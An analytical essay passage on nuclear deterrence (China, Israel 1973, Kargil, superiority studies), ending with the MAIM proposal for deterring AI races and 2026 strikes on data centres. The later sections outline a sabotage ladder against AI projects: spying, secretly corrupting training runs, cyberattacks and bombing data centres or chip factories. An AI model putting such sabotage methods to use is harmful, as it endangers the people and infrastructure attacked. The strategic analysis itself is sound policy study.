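Wu's evidence supports a narrower conclusion than the one he draws. An intelligence estimate shows what analysts believed about China's forces, but a government might accept it and still decide that an attack was worth the risk. Wu did not have access to Soviet estimates and relied partly on a later article by a Russian specialist, Colonel Viktor Stefashin. The American estimate concerned retaliation against the Soviet Union, since the DF-3 could reach American bases in Asia but not American cities. Nobody tested the threshold after 1974, because no later Soviet or American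 government is known to have come as close to attacking China as Moscow did in 1969.

Wu's second study, *Living with Uncertainty*, estimates how much of the Chinese force would have survived an attack. It uses a simplified nuclear exchange model, a more formal version of the earlier calculation of how many of State B's missiles would survive. Wu applied the model to a hypothetical Soviet attack on China in 1984 and hypothetical American attacks in 2000 and 2010, and found that China could not count on retaliating in any of the three.

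China's forces in those years make the result easy to believe. In 1984 most of its missiles were DF-3s, which used liquid fuel and were slow to launch. In 2000 its only missiles that could reach the continental United States were DF-5s in silos, whose survival depended on camouflage. By 2010 China also had the DF-31A, a solid-fuelled missile carried on a truck. But in peacetime China kept its mobile missiles in garrisons and underground shelters, and stored most of its warheads elsewhere. Crews could fit the warheads and disperse if they had warning, but a surprise attack might catch the missiles in their shelters, where collapsing the tunnel entrances would be enough to trap them.

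In his 2013 article, Wu describes four ways to make retaliation certain: building so many weapons that some are bound to survive, keeping a very quiet submarine on patrol at all times, preparing to launch missiles as soon as an attack is detected, and keeping mobile missiles constantly on the move. China did none of these. It had roughly 240 warheads, and American naval intelligence judged both generations of its missile submarines noisy. The older type reportedly never made a deterrent patrol. China could have come closer to assured retaliation by putting its forces on alert, but chose not to. Belfer Center's *Merits of Uncertainty*, the notice of a talk by Wu, attributes this to China's emphasis on the taboo against using nuclear weapons and its preference for political control over survivability.

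Wu takes China's experience as evidence that very little is needed to deter a nuclear attack. That inference works only if somebody wanted to attack. The United States had no dispute with China in 2000 or 2010 that came close to justifying a nuclear war, and many countries without nuclear weapons didn't suffer a nuclear attack in those years either. According to the model, Chinese retaliation was probably far from certain, but the model can't show that the chance of retaliation, rather than the lack of a motive, prevented an attack.

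Other specialists describe China's aims differently. Cunningham and Fravel (2015), in *Assuring Assured Retaliation*, argue that since 1964 China has wanted assured retaliation, meaning the smallest force that could survive a first strike and then inflict unacceptable damage. They used Chinese military texts, more than sixty articles from a Chinese military journal, and interviews with Chinese experts, but they did not interview the officers who plan for or operate the missiles. By their standard, China was only on the verge of achieving its aim in the mid-2000s, when it deployed mobile intercontinental missiles. Fravel and Medeiros (2010), in *China's Search for Assured Retaliation*, had already called it a puzzle that China improved a small and arguably very vulnerable force so slowly for more than three decades.

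The two accounts fit together if China wanted certainty but was not willing to give up much for it. Wu says that China worked hard to make its weapons more survivable, as long as this did not weaken political control. Cunningham and Fravel offer a reason for this patience, which is that the Chinese strategists they studied believed the stakes in any conflict with the United States would be too low for either side to risk nuclear escalation. If so, the chance of retaliation needed to deter an attack would be low too, and an uncertain deterrent could be enough. The strategists would need a more certain deterrent if they came to expect higher stakes. China's recent build-up, which Defense Priorities thinks is probably meant to secure its second-strike capability, may be a sign that its leaders no longer accept uncertain retaliation.

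### Restraint with too many causes

This debate is about why attacks did not happen, and a government may have several reasons for restraint, each sufficient on its own. Betts had this problem when he studied nuclear threats, because he often could not tell whether a state that did what its opponent wanted had given in to the threat, acted for some other reason, or intended to do so all along. Lebow and Stein report that he also found that American leaders' memories often disagreed with the records, and that some threats presidents remembered as successful had never been made. Harry Truman, for example, claimed to have forced the Soviet Union out of Iran in 1946, but no document records a nuclear threat.

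It is also hard to tell whether nuclear weapons kept the peace during the Cold War as a whole, because we can't observe the same period without them. The political scientist John Mueller argues that they were irrelevant to the long peace, because leaders remembered the Second World War and knew that even a conventional sequel would be many times more destructive.

A good test of existential deterrence needs an arsenal that would probably not survive an attack, a government with a strong motive to destroy it, and records of what that government thought. The American records on Berlin and Cuba are excellent, but the Soviet arsenal was already large enough that some retaliation was likely. China's arsenal after 1974 was weak enough, but the motive to destroy it was missing. The early 1950s might be more useful, because the Soviet arsenal was small and Eisenhower seemed tempted by preventive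 war before he firmly rejected it. But the Soviet army could have invaded Western Europe in response, and that alone might have been enough to make him reject it. The Sino-Soviet crisis of 1969 comes closest to a good test, because China's arsenal was tiny and the Soviet defence minister apparently wanted to destroy it. However, Wu could not obtain the Soviet intelligence estimates that would show how much the Politburo feared China's bombs.

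## What nuclear arsenals have failed to prevent

Several countries have attacked nuclear-armed states, and critics of deterrence count these attacks as failures. An attack is easier to interpret than the absence of one, because the victim's nuclear weapons plainly did not deter it.

Ward Wilson's 2008 essay "The Myth of Nuclear Deterrence" gives a long list of conflicts that nuclear arsenals failed to prevent. Culp (2012), in *A Critical Examination of "The Myth of Nuclear Deterrence"*, reports that the list includes the American wars in Korea and Vietnam and the Soviet defeat in Afghanistan. Wilson thought his strongest cases were the attack on Israel in 1973 and Argentina's seizure of the Falklands in 1982. Culp objects that nobody should expect nuclear weapons to prevent civil wars or attacks on remote islands, any more than they expect aspirin to prevent baldness. He also quotes Christoph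 Bluth, who says that the British government had no intention of using nuclear weapons over the Falklands and that Argentina did not expect it to defend the islands at all. If so, Argentina saw no chance of nuclear retaliation, and the case is no evidence against the claim that a small chance deters. The attack on Israel is a much better test of that claim.

### Israel in 1973

Egypt and Syria attacked Israel by surprise in October 1973. Israel had not announced that it had nuclear weapons, so whether nuclear deterrence failed depends on what the attackers believed. Christopher Preble and Lucas Ruiz write in the Stimson Center report on superiority that Presidents Anwar Sadat of Egypt and Hafez al-Assad of Syria both suspected that Israel had them. Culp writes that both governments knew about the programme. The journalist Seymour Hersh reported that the Soviet Union had told Egypt that Israel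 had three working warheads. But Avner Cohen, a historian of the Israeli programme, interviewed Egyptians who claimed to have known about the weapons before the war, and he could not tell whether they had known or only presumed.

Waltz thought this kind of doubt about Israel's arsenal could make an attacker hesitate. If any chance of nuclear retaliation were enough to deter, that doubt should have prevented the war.

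Israel's arsenal may have limited the 1973 war rather than preventing it. Cohen mentions speculation that Egypt and Syria chose modest aims partly because they feared that serious damage to Israeli society might bring nuclear retaliation. After the war, Sadat reportedly told Yigael Yadin, Israel's deputy prime minister, that Israel's nuclear weapons were the reason his army had stopped short of the Sinai passes. Preble and Ruiz give this little weight because it is a single remark made after the war. It also offered Sadat a more dignified reason for stopping than military weakness. Neither Egypt nor Syria has opened the records that might settle the matter.

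The formula for the threshold chance shows how a leader could attack despite such a doubt. Suppose a nuclear strike on Egypt would have been a thousand times as bad as a successful limited war would have been good. If we ignore the other drawbacks of war and of waiting, the threshold is about 0.1 per cent. Israel's weapons, if it had any, were intact, so the chance of a nuclear reply was the chance that Israel would decide to use them. Sadat might have thought that chance was 1 in 10,000 if his army stopped in the Sinai desert and 1 in 2 if it marched on Tel Aviv. If so, he could have kept it below the threshold by stopping in the Sinai. An attacker with limited aims can therefore reduce the chance of retaliation by showing restraint, without having to destroy weapons, as an attacker planning a disarming strike does.

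Such restraint works only if the victim notices it. Culp mentions that Sadat may have used his conversations with Henry Kissinger to let Israel know that Egyptian military action would not threaten its core interests. If so, he took Israel's nuclear weapons seriously and still went to war.

### Kargil and after

Egypt and Syria had no nuclear weapons, but in mid-1999 one nuclear-armed state attacked another when Pakistani forces crossed the Line of Control, which divides Kashmir between India and Pakistan. India drove them out by conventional means. Preble and Ruiz say Pakistan withdrew after its military position collapsed and international opinion turned against it, with the United States pressing it to leave. General V. P. Malik, who commanded the Indian army, later called the Kargil conflict "a limited conventional war under the nuclear shadow". He thought India could fight below the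 level at which nuclear weapons might be used, but had to do so carefully.

It is much less clear what Pakistan's leaders thought they were risking. Many of the relevant Indian and Pakistani documents are still secret, and most of what outsiders know comes from public statements, journalism and memoirs. But India's nuclear weapons did not prevent the incursion, and Pakistan's did not prevent India from responding with force.

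Kargil also complicates a common argument for trusting nuclear deterrence, that states with nuclear weapons have never gone to war with each other. *The Shadow of the Conventional Past* makes this claim, then narrows it to major conventional war. The narrower claim may be true, but Malik's description of Kargil contradicts the broader one. So do the border battles of 1969, which began when Chinese troops ambushed Soviet guards and killed 31 people.

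Attacks on nuclear-armed states have continued. India and Pakistan fought in May 2025, Iran has fired missiles at Israel since 2024, and Ukraine sent troops into Russia's Kursk region in 2024 and struck Russian strategic bombers in 2025. In each case the attacker knew, or had every reason to assume, that its enemy had nuclear weapons. Kursk and the Iranian missiles also show that nuclear weapons can fail to protect a state's own soil, not just disputed territory. The bomber strikes are the hardest to reconcile with existential deterrence, because Ukraine hit part of the force that is supposed to deter attack. But they came nowhere near disarming Russia, which still had its nuclear missiles.

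### The reply that survival was not at stake

Defenders of nuclear deterrence answer that none of these attacks threatened to destroy the state attacked. Egypt and Syria fought over land that Israel had captured in 1967, Pakistan wanted mountain positions in Kashmir, and Ukraine could not have conquered Russia from Kursk. According to Culp, even Wilson concedes that the practical record does not count against the claim that nuclear weapons deter attacks on a nuclear state's homeland, although his theoretical objections still apply. Wilson wrote that before the attacks of the 2020s, but he could still say the same about attacks meant to destroy the state.

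The reply is reasonable, but it gives up the claim that *any* chance of nuclear retaliation stops an attack. Bundy can accept all of these cases because his own argument was about resort to nuclear war. If Sadat suspected that Israel had nuclear weapons, he accepted some chance of losing a city in order to fight for the Sinai desert. Defenders of the stronger claim have to say that he thought the chance was exactly zero, which would make his later remark to Yadin hard to understand.

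The argument also becomes circular if its defenders decide after every attack that the victim's survival was not at stake, because no attack could then count against the theory. They would have to say in advance which acts nuclear weapons deter. An invasion that aims to overthrow the government would be a fair test, because an outsider could recognise one when it began. But few countries have suffered such an invasion since 1945, so the absence of one against a nuclear state is weaker evidence than it seems.

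Wilson and Culp also disagree about what would show that deterrence had worked. Wilson wants proof that a government had firmly decided to attack and then stopped because of the threat. Culp thinks this standard is excessive, because leaders consider retaliation while they are deciding. He would accept evidence that the threat kept leaders from seriously considering an attack or made them require stronger reasons to launch one. Culp's standard is better. By that standard, the 1973 war could count as a partial success for Israel's nuclear weapons if Egyptian records ever showed that fear of those weapons had kept the army out of the passes.

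Bluth tries to apply something like this standard to the Soviet Union. He argues that the Western nuclear threat, together with Stalin's death, led Soviet leaders to abandon the Leninist doctrine that war with the capitalist states was inevitable and to try to keep conflicts local. A change of doctrine is better evidence than the absence of war alone. But Stalin's death could explain much of the change, and the West had many weapons by then, so this is not evidence about small arsenals.

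Wilson also disputes the claim that one detonation is damage enough, because leaders have often fought on after losing cities. Germany did not surrender when Hamburg burned, nor Britain when Coventry did, and Japan endured months of fire bombing in 1945. Culp answers that deciding whether to surrender is very different from deciding whether to attack. When the fire bombing began, Japan had been at war with the United States for more than three years and had lost over a million soldiers. Those raids killed 150,000 to 250,000 people over five months, while a nuclear attack that killed a tenth of greater Tokyo would have killed about 700,000 at once. Japan's leaders might have reacted quite differently to such a loss in the first week of the war. Culp is right about the difference, but it also supports Lieber and Press, who worry most about leaders who are already fighting and have suffered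 heavy losses.

### Why nuclear weapons may permit small wars

Kargil may be an example of the stability–instability paradox, in which small attacks become safer because nuclear war is so unlikely. Suppose a mountain ridge is worth 1 to Pakistan, and it would lose 1,000 in a nuclear war. If its leaders think there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that the fighting will become nuclear, their expected loss from nuclear war is 0.1, much less than the ridge is worth. If they think the chance is 1 in 100, the expected loss is 10, and they should not attack.

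A government may also expect its nuclear weapons to shield it from a conventional response. Pakistan could have hoped that India would not send its full army against a nuclear-armed neighbour. India's caution in 1999 suggests that this hope was partly justified, but India still fought, and Pakistan lost the positions it had taken.

The paradox is hard to reconcile with Jervis's argument that conventional war between nuclear powers is too dangerous because it might escalate. If escalation is unlikely, small wars are fairly safe and nuclear weapons do little to prevent them. If it is likely, the weapons prevent small wars too, but a leader who starts one by mistake is in far greater danger. Supporters of existential deterrence can't claim both that the weapons make limited war very dangerous and that the risk of nuclear war is negligible.

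The political scientist Devin Hagerty interprets an earlier Indian–Pakistani crisis, in 1990, as a case of existential deterrence. In his view, the two governments avoided war because neither could be sure that the other would not use nuclear weapons. The case is attractive for the theory because this explanation relies on doubt rather than on large arsenals or elaborate war plans. But the interpretation needs evidence that at least one government wanted a war, and that nuclear weapons stopped it rather than the expected harm of a conventional war or pressure from abroad.

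The political scientist Vipin Narang's work suggests that those causes are hard to separate. Narang (2010), in *Posturing for Peace?*, argues that until 1998 Pakistan had a "catalytic" posture, meaning it intended its nuclear capability mainly to bring a powerful friend into a crisis on its side. If that describes 1990, Pakistan's weapons could have helped to keep the peace by alarming the United States, even if India was not much afraid of them. Both explanations give the weapons some credit, but only Hagerty's relies on the attacker's fear of nuclear retaliation.

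### Does possession deter, or posture?

No statistical study can directly test whether a small arsenal deters a disarming strike, because no state has ever launched such a strike against a nuclear power. Researchers have therefore studied related questions, such as how often nuclear states suffer conventional attacks and who wins the crises they are involved in.

Narang (2013), in *What Does it Take to Deter?*, accuses earlier studies of an "existential bias" because they recorded only whether a state had nuclear weapons, and so treated all nuclear states as the same. Narang compared nuclear *postures*, meaning the forces a state deploys, its plans for using them and the control it keeps over them. He focused mainly on regional powers such as India and Pakistan, and distinguished the catalytic posture from *assured retaliation*, in which a state prepares to answer a nuclear attack, and *asymmetric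 escalation*, in which it prepares to use nuclear weapons first if it is losing to a conventional attack.

Narang found that nuclear postures do not deter equally well. H-Diplo/ISSF's *ISSF Roundtable 7 17*, on his later book, quotes his conclusion that asymmetric escalation "seems to work and successfully deter conventional conflict". Shaw, in *Posture Matters, but Stability Matters More*, thinks the book demolishes the common assumption that possessing a nuclear weapon provides deterrence. Narang himself is more careful, and told MIT News that nuclear weapons do not *always* deter conventional conflict by themselves.

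The 1999 Kargil conflict fits Vipin Narang's finding that assured retaliation does not reliably deter conventional attacks. Pakistan adopted a posture of asymmetric escalation in 1998, while India kept its posture of assured retaliation, which is meant to deter nuclear attack. A year later, Pakistani troops crossed the Line of Control.

One weakness of Narang's comparison is that states choose their postures. Some reviewers in the roundtable argued that the threats a state faces explain most of those choices. If so, a state's posture and the number of attacks it suffers may have a common cause. But a state would probably adopt asymmetric escalation because it feared invasion, which should make the posture look less effective than it is. The small number of regional nuclear powers is a more serious problem. Narang can compare Pakistan before and after it changed its posture in 1998, while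 India's stayed the same, but anything else that changed in South Asia around that time could also explain a difference.

Narang's study tests whether nuclear weapons deter conventional attack, rather than a disarming strike. If his result is right, Bundy is wrong to disregard declared policies and war plans in the case of conventional war, and a state that wants its nuclear weapons to prevent an invasion has to show that it might use them early. Narang calls this disturbing, because weapons kept ready for early use are also more likely to go off by mistake.

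### Does superiority win crises?

A larger group of studies is about which side gets its way once a crisis between nuclear powers has begun. In *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve*, the political scientist Matthew Kroenig (2013) examined 52 pairs of states in nuclear crises and found that the side with nuclear superiority, which he defines as a larger arsenal, was more likely to win. The result held after he allowed for conventional strength and for states choosing which crises to enter. He also found some evidence that the political stakes matter. Kroenig argues that the superior side will run a greater risk of nuclear war because it expects to suffer less in one.

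Kroenig's study is mostly about coercion. In his 2018 book, he describes a rare case of successful nuclear *compellence*, the use of threats to make an opponent do something it would otherwise refuse to do. A state can be bad at compellence and still be safe from attack, so even if all of Kroenig's results are correct, a weak nuclear state that loses most of its disputes may never have to worry about a disarming strike.

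The result also depends on who counts as the winner. Kroenig treats the 1969 border crisis as successful compellence because China agreed to negotiate. Preble and Ruiz reply that China conceded nothing of substance and that the two sides settled the border only after the Soviet Union collapsed. The secret deal over the missiles in Turkey makes the Cuban crisis look less like an American victory.

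With so few crises, a couple of such judgements can matter a lot. Suppose the stronger side won 15 of 20 crises. If each crisis were a coin toss, it would win at least 15 only about 2 per cent of the time, so superiority would seem to help. If we change two of those victories to defeats, the stronger side has 13 wins, and coin tosses would give it at least that many about 13 per cent of the time. Kroenig's real sample has a similar problem, because one crisis with several participants can supply several of his 52 pairs, and a disputed judgement about that crisis may affect them all.

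A Stimson Center commentary on the book makes the related point that conclusions about nuclear superiority depend on a few key cases, which do not include the crises over the Congo and Angola. In *How to Think About Nuclear Crises* (2019), Mark Bell and Julia Macdonald note that some studies find nuclear weapons have no effect on crisis outcomes, while others find a limited or substantial one. They think this disagreement is to be expected, because some crises work differently from others and the results depend on the choice of cases, the coding and the statistical model.

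Whether the 1973 war counts as a success or a failure of nuclear deterrence depends on which confrontation is examined. Wilson treats the war as a failure of Israeli deterrence. Kroenig counts the superpower confrontation at the end of the war as an American success, arguing that a nearly two-to-one advantage in warheads helped keep Soviet forces out of the Middle East. Preble and Ruiz doubt this because the Soviet Union had ample reason not to fight the United States over Egypt and Syria. American intelligence had also reported that Soviet nuclear weapons were on their way to Egypt, but later research found that the reports were wrong.

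Preble and Ruiz also criticise Kroenig's use of witnesses. He discounts former Kennedy officials who said in 1982 that nuclear superiority had not mattered in the Cuban missile crisis, because they were campaigning against President Reagan's arms build-up. But he accepts Indian officials' accounts of Kargil, which nobody can check because the archives are closed. The criticism is fair, but Preble and Ruiz's own position has a weakness. They argue that each crisis is unique and can't support a general law, yet they conclude from four crises that superiority does not compel.

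They also repeat an objection from Todd Sechser, another political scientist. If the larger arsenal always produces the greater resolve, both sides should know who will win and no crisis should occur. If they don't know which arsenal is larger, the difference can't affect what they do. This objection is too simple, because Kroenig also allows for the stakes, which differ between the two sides and are harder to observe than missiles. Superiority could then make victory more likely but not certain, and a state with the smaller arsenal could still enter a crisis because it cared more than its opponent, or hoped it did.

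Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann rejected Kroenig's claim in "Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail", a study of coercive threats published in the same 2013 journal issue. According to Preble and Ruiz, Sechser and Fuhrmann found in their 2017 book that states with nuclear weapons succeeded in 16 per cent of their attempts to coerce states without them, while states without nuclear weapons succeeded in 33 per cent of theirs. These figures are hard to reconcile with the idea that nuclear weapons are useful for blackmail.

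Sechser and Fuhrmann's results do not show that nuclear weapons reduce a state's chances of success, because nuclear states may make harder demands. A superpower that insists on a change of government will fail more often than a small state that asks for the return of a fishing boat. A count of threats also leaves out governments that gave way before anyone threatened them. Their work, like Kroenig's study, is about coercion, so they could be right that nuclear weapons are poor instruments of blackmail, and Waltz could still be right that a few of them protect their owner.

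Research on crises between very unequal opponents supports the same conclusion. Preble and Ruiz cite work by Lauren Sukin and Abby Fanlo, which finds that a numerical advantage brings no coercive benefit or even backfires, because the weaker side is often more determined when its survival is at stake. James Lebovic makes similar criticisms in his 2023 book *The False Promise of Superiority*, which examines American deterrence since the Cold War.

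### What counts as superiority

Most of these studies measure the nuclear balance by counting warheads. Preble and Ruiz cite David Logan's "The Nuclear Balance Is What States Make of It" (2022) for the view that numbers alone are inadequate. They also quote Rachel Whitlark, who says that a count ignores how sophisticated the weapons are, how a state deploys them and what systems support them. According to Preble and Ruiz, neither India nor Pakistan reliably knew in 1999 which of them was ahead. If so, the balance is unlikely to have emboldened either government.

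Counting warheads is particularly unhelpful for existential deterrence, because an attacker cares about the chance that at least one weapon survives and reaches its target. Five warheads on a hidden submarine are a better deterrent than fifty on a single airfield. Suppose that State A has 1,000 warheads, State B has 500 on hidden submarines, and State C has five in silos that A has located. A is superior to both, but it cannot disarm B and might well disarm C. A study that records only whether a state is superior treats the two cases as equivalent.

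Charles Glaser raises the opposite problem in an H-Diplo/ISSF roundtable on Kroenig's book. Kroenig measures damage by the warheads a state can launch, the cities they would destroy and the people they would kill. Glaser thinks that once tens of warheads have hit a country's major cities, further differences matter very little, since fire, fallout and social collapse would ruin it anyway. His objection is strong for the United States and Russia, but it doesn't apply to a state with five exposed missiles, where superiority may decide whether the attacker loses any cities.

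Kyungwon Suh's *Nuclear balance and the initiation of nuclear crises* (2023) examines whether superiority affects who starts a nuclear crisis, a question closer to deterrence. According to the theory of the nuclear revolution, it should not, because a state that can retaliate has no reason to care whether its opponent has more weapons. If Kroenig is right, weaker states should be reluctant to start crises they expect to lose. The two best-documented cases do not fit this prediction. China was far weaker than the Soviet Union when its troops opened fire in 1969, and the Soviet Union was far weaker than the United States when Khrushchev sent missiles to Cuba. In both cases, the weaker state acted partly because it felt threatened by the stronger one. Superiority may therefore make waiting riskier for the weaker state and provoke the challenge it is supposed to discourage.

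## What an AI power could strike back with after an attack

A state that is falling behind in artificial intelligence may also see waiting as dangerous. If it expects a rival's lead to keep growing, it has a reason to attack the rival's AI project while an attack could still help. Fear of a reprisal might deter it, and how much it has to fear depends on what the rival could still do after the attack. A *reprisal* here is any cyber, conventional or nuclear strike that a state makes after an attack on its AI project.

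### Three acts to deter

Arguments about AI and deterrence often run together three different acts. Suppose that State A is ahead in AI and State B is behind.

| Act | Who might do it | Who tries to prevent it | The threat that might prevent it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racing to superintelligence | A | B | B will sabotage A's project |
| Sabotaging a rival's AI project | B | A | A will carry out a reprisal |
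| Using an AI lead to coerce or disarm a rival | A | B | B will retaliate with the weapons it still has |

*Superintelligence* means AI far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. B fears that A would use it to dictate terms or to destroy B's means of defending itself. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* considers one way this could happen, a "wonder weapon" that overrides cyber defences and disables an enemy's command systems. It adds that experts disagree about how soon superintelligence will arrive and how much it would change world politics.

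B would have little reason to sabotage A's project unless it expected A to misuse the result. But a threat that prevents one of these acts may not prevent another. A's missiles may deter B from bombing A's data centres but not from secretly tampering with A's software. Similarly, B's missiles may protect it from invasion without slowing A's research.

### How MAIM would work

In March 2025, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, as a way to deter states from racing for dominance through AI. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang then ran the data company Scale AI. Under MAIM, states would threaten to sabotage any project that looked like a bid for such dominance. The three thought the leading AI powers were already in this position, because a large AI project is fairly easy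 to sabotage.

Sabotage could begin quietly and become more violent. B would first spy on A's laboratories to learn how far A had got. It could then corrupt a training run, the long computation that produces a model, so that the model came out worse than expected and A's engineers blamed themselves. If that did not slow A enough, B could openly use cyberattacks to shut down A's data centres and, as a last step, bomb them. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, in its summary of the argument, also lists energy infrastructure as a target for physical strikes.

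The name recalls mutual assured destruction, but MAIM relies on denial rather than punishment, because B would sabotage A's project before it succeeded. B also avoids the problem David Lewis discussed, of having to carry out a threat when doing so no longer serves any purpose. TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, a short version of the argument, says that a dangerous AI project must "provoke retaliation", but it describes a pre-emptive attack.

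To deter A, a threat that would only deny it superintelligence has to be much more likely to succeed than a threat of nuclear punishment. Suppose that superintelligence would be worth 100 to A, that the project costs 10, and that s is the chance that sabotage stops it. A can expect 100(1 − s) − 10 from racing, so it should race unless s is above 90 per cent. If protecting the project cost another 40, A should give up once s passed 50 per cent. A small chance of sabotage would deter A only if the sabotage might lead to something much worse than losing the project, such as a war.

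In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) respond to critics who doubted that MAIM could work as nuclear deterrence has, because retaliation would be unreliable and a saboteur hard to identify. They reply that MAIM "doesn't depend on retaliation" and compare it to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme before it produced a weapon. A state does not need to know who would sabotage its project, as long as it expects that somebody will.

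Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that a race to superintelligence would tempt rivals to attack with or without MAIM. To make those attacks less hasty, they propose that states set out a ladder of increasingly severe sabotage, discuss which projects they could not tolerate, and inspect one another's data centres. The clearest limit they suggest is a ban on what they call an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems do AI research entirely by themselves. They expect such research to take months or years to produce superintelligence, leaving rivals time to act. If A raced anyway, growing sabotage would still slow it down and reveal how determined it was. They want MAIM to hold only for some years, until states can agree on something easier to verify.

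Fear of sabotage can deter an AI power even if nobody has a second-strike capability. But that leaves open how it would respond once a rival had attacked. Anonymity also helps the saboteur, because the victim cannot safely hit back if it does not know who corrupted its training run. A missile strike on a data centre would leave much less doubt about who was responsible.

MAIM also reverses a basic rule of nuclear stability. Wohlstetter wanted retaliatory forces that could survive an attack, because exposed forces invite one. Hendrycks and Khoja want AI projects to stay visible and vulnerable, and they warn that a rival could see heavy protection as a drastic escalation. A state that followed this advice could lose a large part of its AI capacity in one attack.

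### Attacks on data centres in 2026

On 1 March 2026, a day after the United States and Israel began their war on Iran, Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates. Another drone landed near a site in Bahrain and damaged it. At the time, Tom's Hardware's *Drones attack several AWS Middle East region data centers amid Iran war* (2026) reported that it was unclear whether Iran had aimed at them. Hindustan Times' *The Gulf’s AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone*, a Wall Street Journal report from about six months later, treats them as deliberate targets.

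The drones started fires, and the water used to fight them did more damage. By the time of the Journal's report, Amazon had restored just five services at each location, while more than 130 were still disrupted in Abu Dhabi and 140 in Bahrain. Some customers permanently lost data, according to *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (Markovic, 2026). A second Bahrain site suffered damage in April. TechSpot's *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain* (2026) reports another strike in July, this time with cruise missiles, though the claim that the hub was destroyed comes from Iran.

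These sites ran cloud services such as banking apps and did not train advanced AI. AI data centres tend to be much larger, which makes them easier to hit. The Journal gives an estimated cost of at least $50 billion per gigawatt of capacity, so the five-gigawatt campus planned for the Emirates would cost at least $250 billion. EnterpriseAM's *Gulf champions and Western firms are staying the course on AI infrastructure* (2026) reports that the Emirates may now spread the project across the country, and that Iran's Revolutionary Guards have listed 18 companies as potential targets. Even so, work has continued on more than $100 billion of AI projects in the Gulf.

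In October, Ukraine attacked data centres that mattered more directly to AI. Its drones struck three belonging to Yandex, Russia's leading internet company, on the 8th, 9th and 11th, and an AI centre of Sberbank, the country's largest bank, on the 14th. According to The New Indian Express' *Ukraine's strikes on Russian data centers disrupt key services*, Yandex had rehearsed losing one of its six data centres, but not three within four days.

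Meduza's *Ukrainian strikes on Yandex’s data centers could set back Russia’s AI development* (2026) concludes that fire and smoke probably seriously damaged Yandex's three supercomputers. Removing the soot could take months, and replacing ruined Nvidia chips could take years because they are scarce. The Moscow Times' *Russia’s AI Ambitions Take a Hit With Ukrainian Data Center Strikes* (2026) reports that Russia's AI industry was already struggling to get enough chips and electricity.

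Russia's nuclear weapons did not prevent these attacks or earlier Ukrainian attacks on Russian soil. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk* describes the Yandex strikes as retaliation for Russian attacks on Ukrainian data centres. Iran and Ukraine were both retaliating for attacks on themselves, and neither is a leading AI power, so a country evidently does not need advanced AI to destroy another country's.

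Preparation can limit the damage. On 23 September, a Russian attack destroyed the Kyiv data centre of the web-hosting company MiroHost, but only about one customer in twenty was affected. The company had reserved computing capacity in Poland, the Czech Republic and Slovakia, according to *Наше цифрове життя все більше залежить від дата-центрів. Як ми їх захищаємо?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), the Ukrainian version of a Scientific American article. An AI laboratory would find this much harder, since it can't easily rent a second supercomputer.

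### How long an attack would delay the project

In a quantitative model, physical attacks on American and Chinese computing power delayed superintelligence by roughly one to five years. The delay was never more than three years if the attack came in the last year before superintelligence.

The model sets the amount of computation needed for superintelligence and projects when each country would reach that amount. Progress comes from more and better chips, and from better algorithms, which get more out of the same chips. Algorithms improve faster when researchers have more computing power for experiments. China starts with about 14 per cent of the world's computing power, but its share falls to 9 per cent by the time of the attack, on the assumption that smuggling, legal imports and remote access to foreign chips will all have become harder. The model then removes some of a country's computing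 power and calculates how much later that country would reach superintelligence.

| What the attacker destroys | Effect on the defender's progress |
|---|---|
| The largest data centres, with 50 to 90 per cent of existing computing power | A short delay, because new chips soon outnumber the lost ones |
| The factories that make and package advanced chips | At best nearly ten times the delay, but only if the attack comes early |
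| Data centres and factories together | Not much more delay at best, but a late attack is still useful |
| Both, followed by 90 per cent of new computing power every month | The longest delay |

The first result follows from how fast the stock of chips is growing. Suppose a country's computing power triples every year, from 1 unit to 3 and then to 9. An attack destroys nine-tenths of the first unit, but factories still deliver 2 new units the next year and 6 the year after. The country then has 2.1 units instead of 3 after one year, and 8.1 instead of 9 after two.

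Attacking the factories that make advanced chips stops deliveries of new ones. There are no more than about ten such factories, so this looks much more efficient than bombing dozens of data centres. However, it works best years before superintelligence, when a government has the least evidence that such a drastic step is needed. By the time the danger is obvious, the defender may already have installed most of the chips it needs.

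The defender can also commandeer computing power that companies were using for other purposes. In the model, it can give nine-tenths of whatever survives to the leading AI project. Suppose a country has 100 units of computing power, 20 of which belong to the leading company. An attack destroys 70 units, including all of the company's own, and the government gives the company nine-tenths of the remaining 30. The company now has 27 units, more than before the attack. In the model, commandeering almost cancels the effect of a single combined attack on data centres and factories.

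These estimates depend heavily on the defender's determination. The model assumes that someone keeps paying for new data centres on the original schedule after an attack destroys the old ones. Investors might refuse, and the government might not replace their money. The model also leaves out cyberattacks and attacks on researchers. Russia's experience suggests that a country that cannot buy replacement chips may take much longer to recover than one that can. But the delay would be shorter if researchers can improve algorithms with less computing power than the model assumes.

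An attack of this size would also be very difficult, because the attacker would have to hit several dozen targets, each of which might contain several buildings. In the model, an American attack on China would be hard and a Chinese attack on the United States almost infeasible, because China would have more targets to hit and fewer forces able to reach them. China also depends on Nvidia chips, so it would harm itself by attacking the factories that make them.

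Even a one-year delay is much longer than a government would normally wait to respond to an attack. Unless A was willing to wait that long, it would have to retaliate with whatever had survived.

### What the attacked state would have left

A's trained models would be the easiest thing to save. The *weights* of a model are the numbers it learned in training, and anyone who has them and suitable computers can run it. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, which fits on a portable hard drive. A could keep copies in embassies, military bases and allied countries. As with the hidden warheads that Waltz imagined, B could never be sure of finding them all, and the copies would be much cheaper than warheads.

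But every additional copy gives a thief another chance. Hendrycks and Khoja think security at most AI laboratories is remarkably lax, so a state that spread its best model widely might let the enemy it wanted to deter steal it. The copies may also share a hidden fault, because if B corrupted the model before A copied it, every copy would be corrupt.

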